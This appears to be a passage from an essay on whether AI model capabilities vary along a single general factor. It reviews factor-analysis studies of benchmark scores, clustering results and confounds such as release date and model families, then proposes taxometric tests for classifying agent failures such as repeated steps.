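AI researchers have mostly used *factor analysis*. They start with a table of models' scores on *benchmarks*, or standard tests, and look for a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. They measure a factor's importance by how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. Some report this as a share of the total variance, and others as a share of the *common variance*, which excludes variation specific to a single test.

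Early studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the largest of these, comprehension, was closely related to model size. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor, but a single factor did not fit the data well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports one dominant dimension even in tests of Danish.

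Newer studies also find one dominant factor. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance |
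| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | 83 | 8 | 75% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance, 74.5% of common variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that another team, using a more permissive rule, found eight in 2026. Zhu's own rule gave only one, but when used to predict scores on tests of paid work, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a single average. This advantage held only for the simpler prediction methods, and the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

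The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model a single number. According to Zhu, the work behind it, by Ho and colleagues, places 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. This makes models easy to compare, but the index can't be evidence that ability has only one dimension, because it is built on that assumption.

### What a single factor leaves open

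It would be natural to conclude that AI models differ by degree along one line, but two groups can produce the same result. Each of the four habits of the Leeds and Cork assistants appears in half of the 2,000 assistants, and any two habits have a correlation of 0.64. The largest component then accounts for

(1 + 3 × 0.64) / 4 = 73%

of the total variance, about as much as in the studies of benchmarks. Yet these assistants come in exactly two groups, with no scale between them. Factor analysis describes whatever it finds in terms of dimensions, so it can't tell us whether a dimension is really a division into groups.

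Clustering is biased towards finding groups. A standard clustering program told to find two groups will return two, even from a school class whose heights vary smoothly. Zhu tried three clustering methods on 409 model configurations, and two clusters scored best on a common measure of fit every time, but that measure can only compare solutions with at least two clusters. One cluster contained 302 mostly older, weaker configurations and the other 107 newer, stronger ones, and Zhu treats them as tiers on a single scale. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* reports a similar result from clustering children with autism or ADHD. The clusters seemed to differ in severity, so the researchers ran a taxometric analysis to check whether a continuum fitted better.

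Separate abilities can also look like one if they all improve over time. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to do better on every test. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true change could be zero.

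The models are also not independent cases. Many leaderboard entries are the same model at different settings, and different models may share ancestors, so counting every entry gives large families too much weight. When Zhu kept only one entry for each base model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A family with many entries could also look like a natural group only because its members are near copies.

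Zhu did not apply Meehl's test, and these scores would not suit it well. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so dividing them into ten slices would leave nine or ten in each, too few to estimate a covariance reliably. On some of the hardest tests, most models score near zero and a few do much better, which can look like a small separate group even when none exists. Meehl's test also assumes that scores are unrelated within each group, but general progress would make them related.

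Even a clear answer would be about capability, and most taxonomies of agents or failures classify something else. A better test for agents would measure how quickly each one adapts when a button changes its effect, how far ahead it plans, and how long it sticks to a goal. Researchers would need many agents with separate origins, which may be hard to find.

Failures are more promising, because researchers can collect thousands of runs. To find out whether "repeating steps" covers two distinct conditions, they could sort runs by the number of repetitions and check whether the covariance of two other symptoms peaks in the middle. They would have to choose runs on different tasks, since 50 attempts at the same task might all fail in the same way. A peak would be evidence of two groups, but researchers would still have to look for the cause, perhaps by restoring lost results to the agent's context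 and seeing which runs recover.

If there were no peak, the repetitions might still have a common cause that varied by degree, such as how much of the conversation the agent had lost. Similarly, high blood pressure has causes and predicts strokes, but doctors don't think a person becomes a different kind of patient on crossing the threshold for treatment. If the repetitions varied in this way, a developer would do better to record how much of the conversation was missing than to argue about which runs count as repetition.
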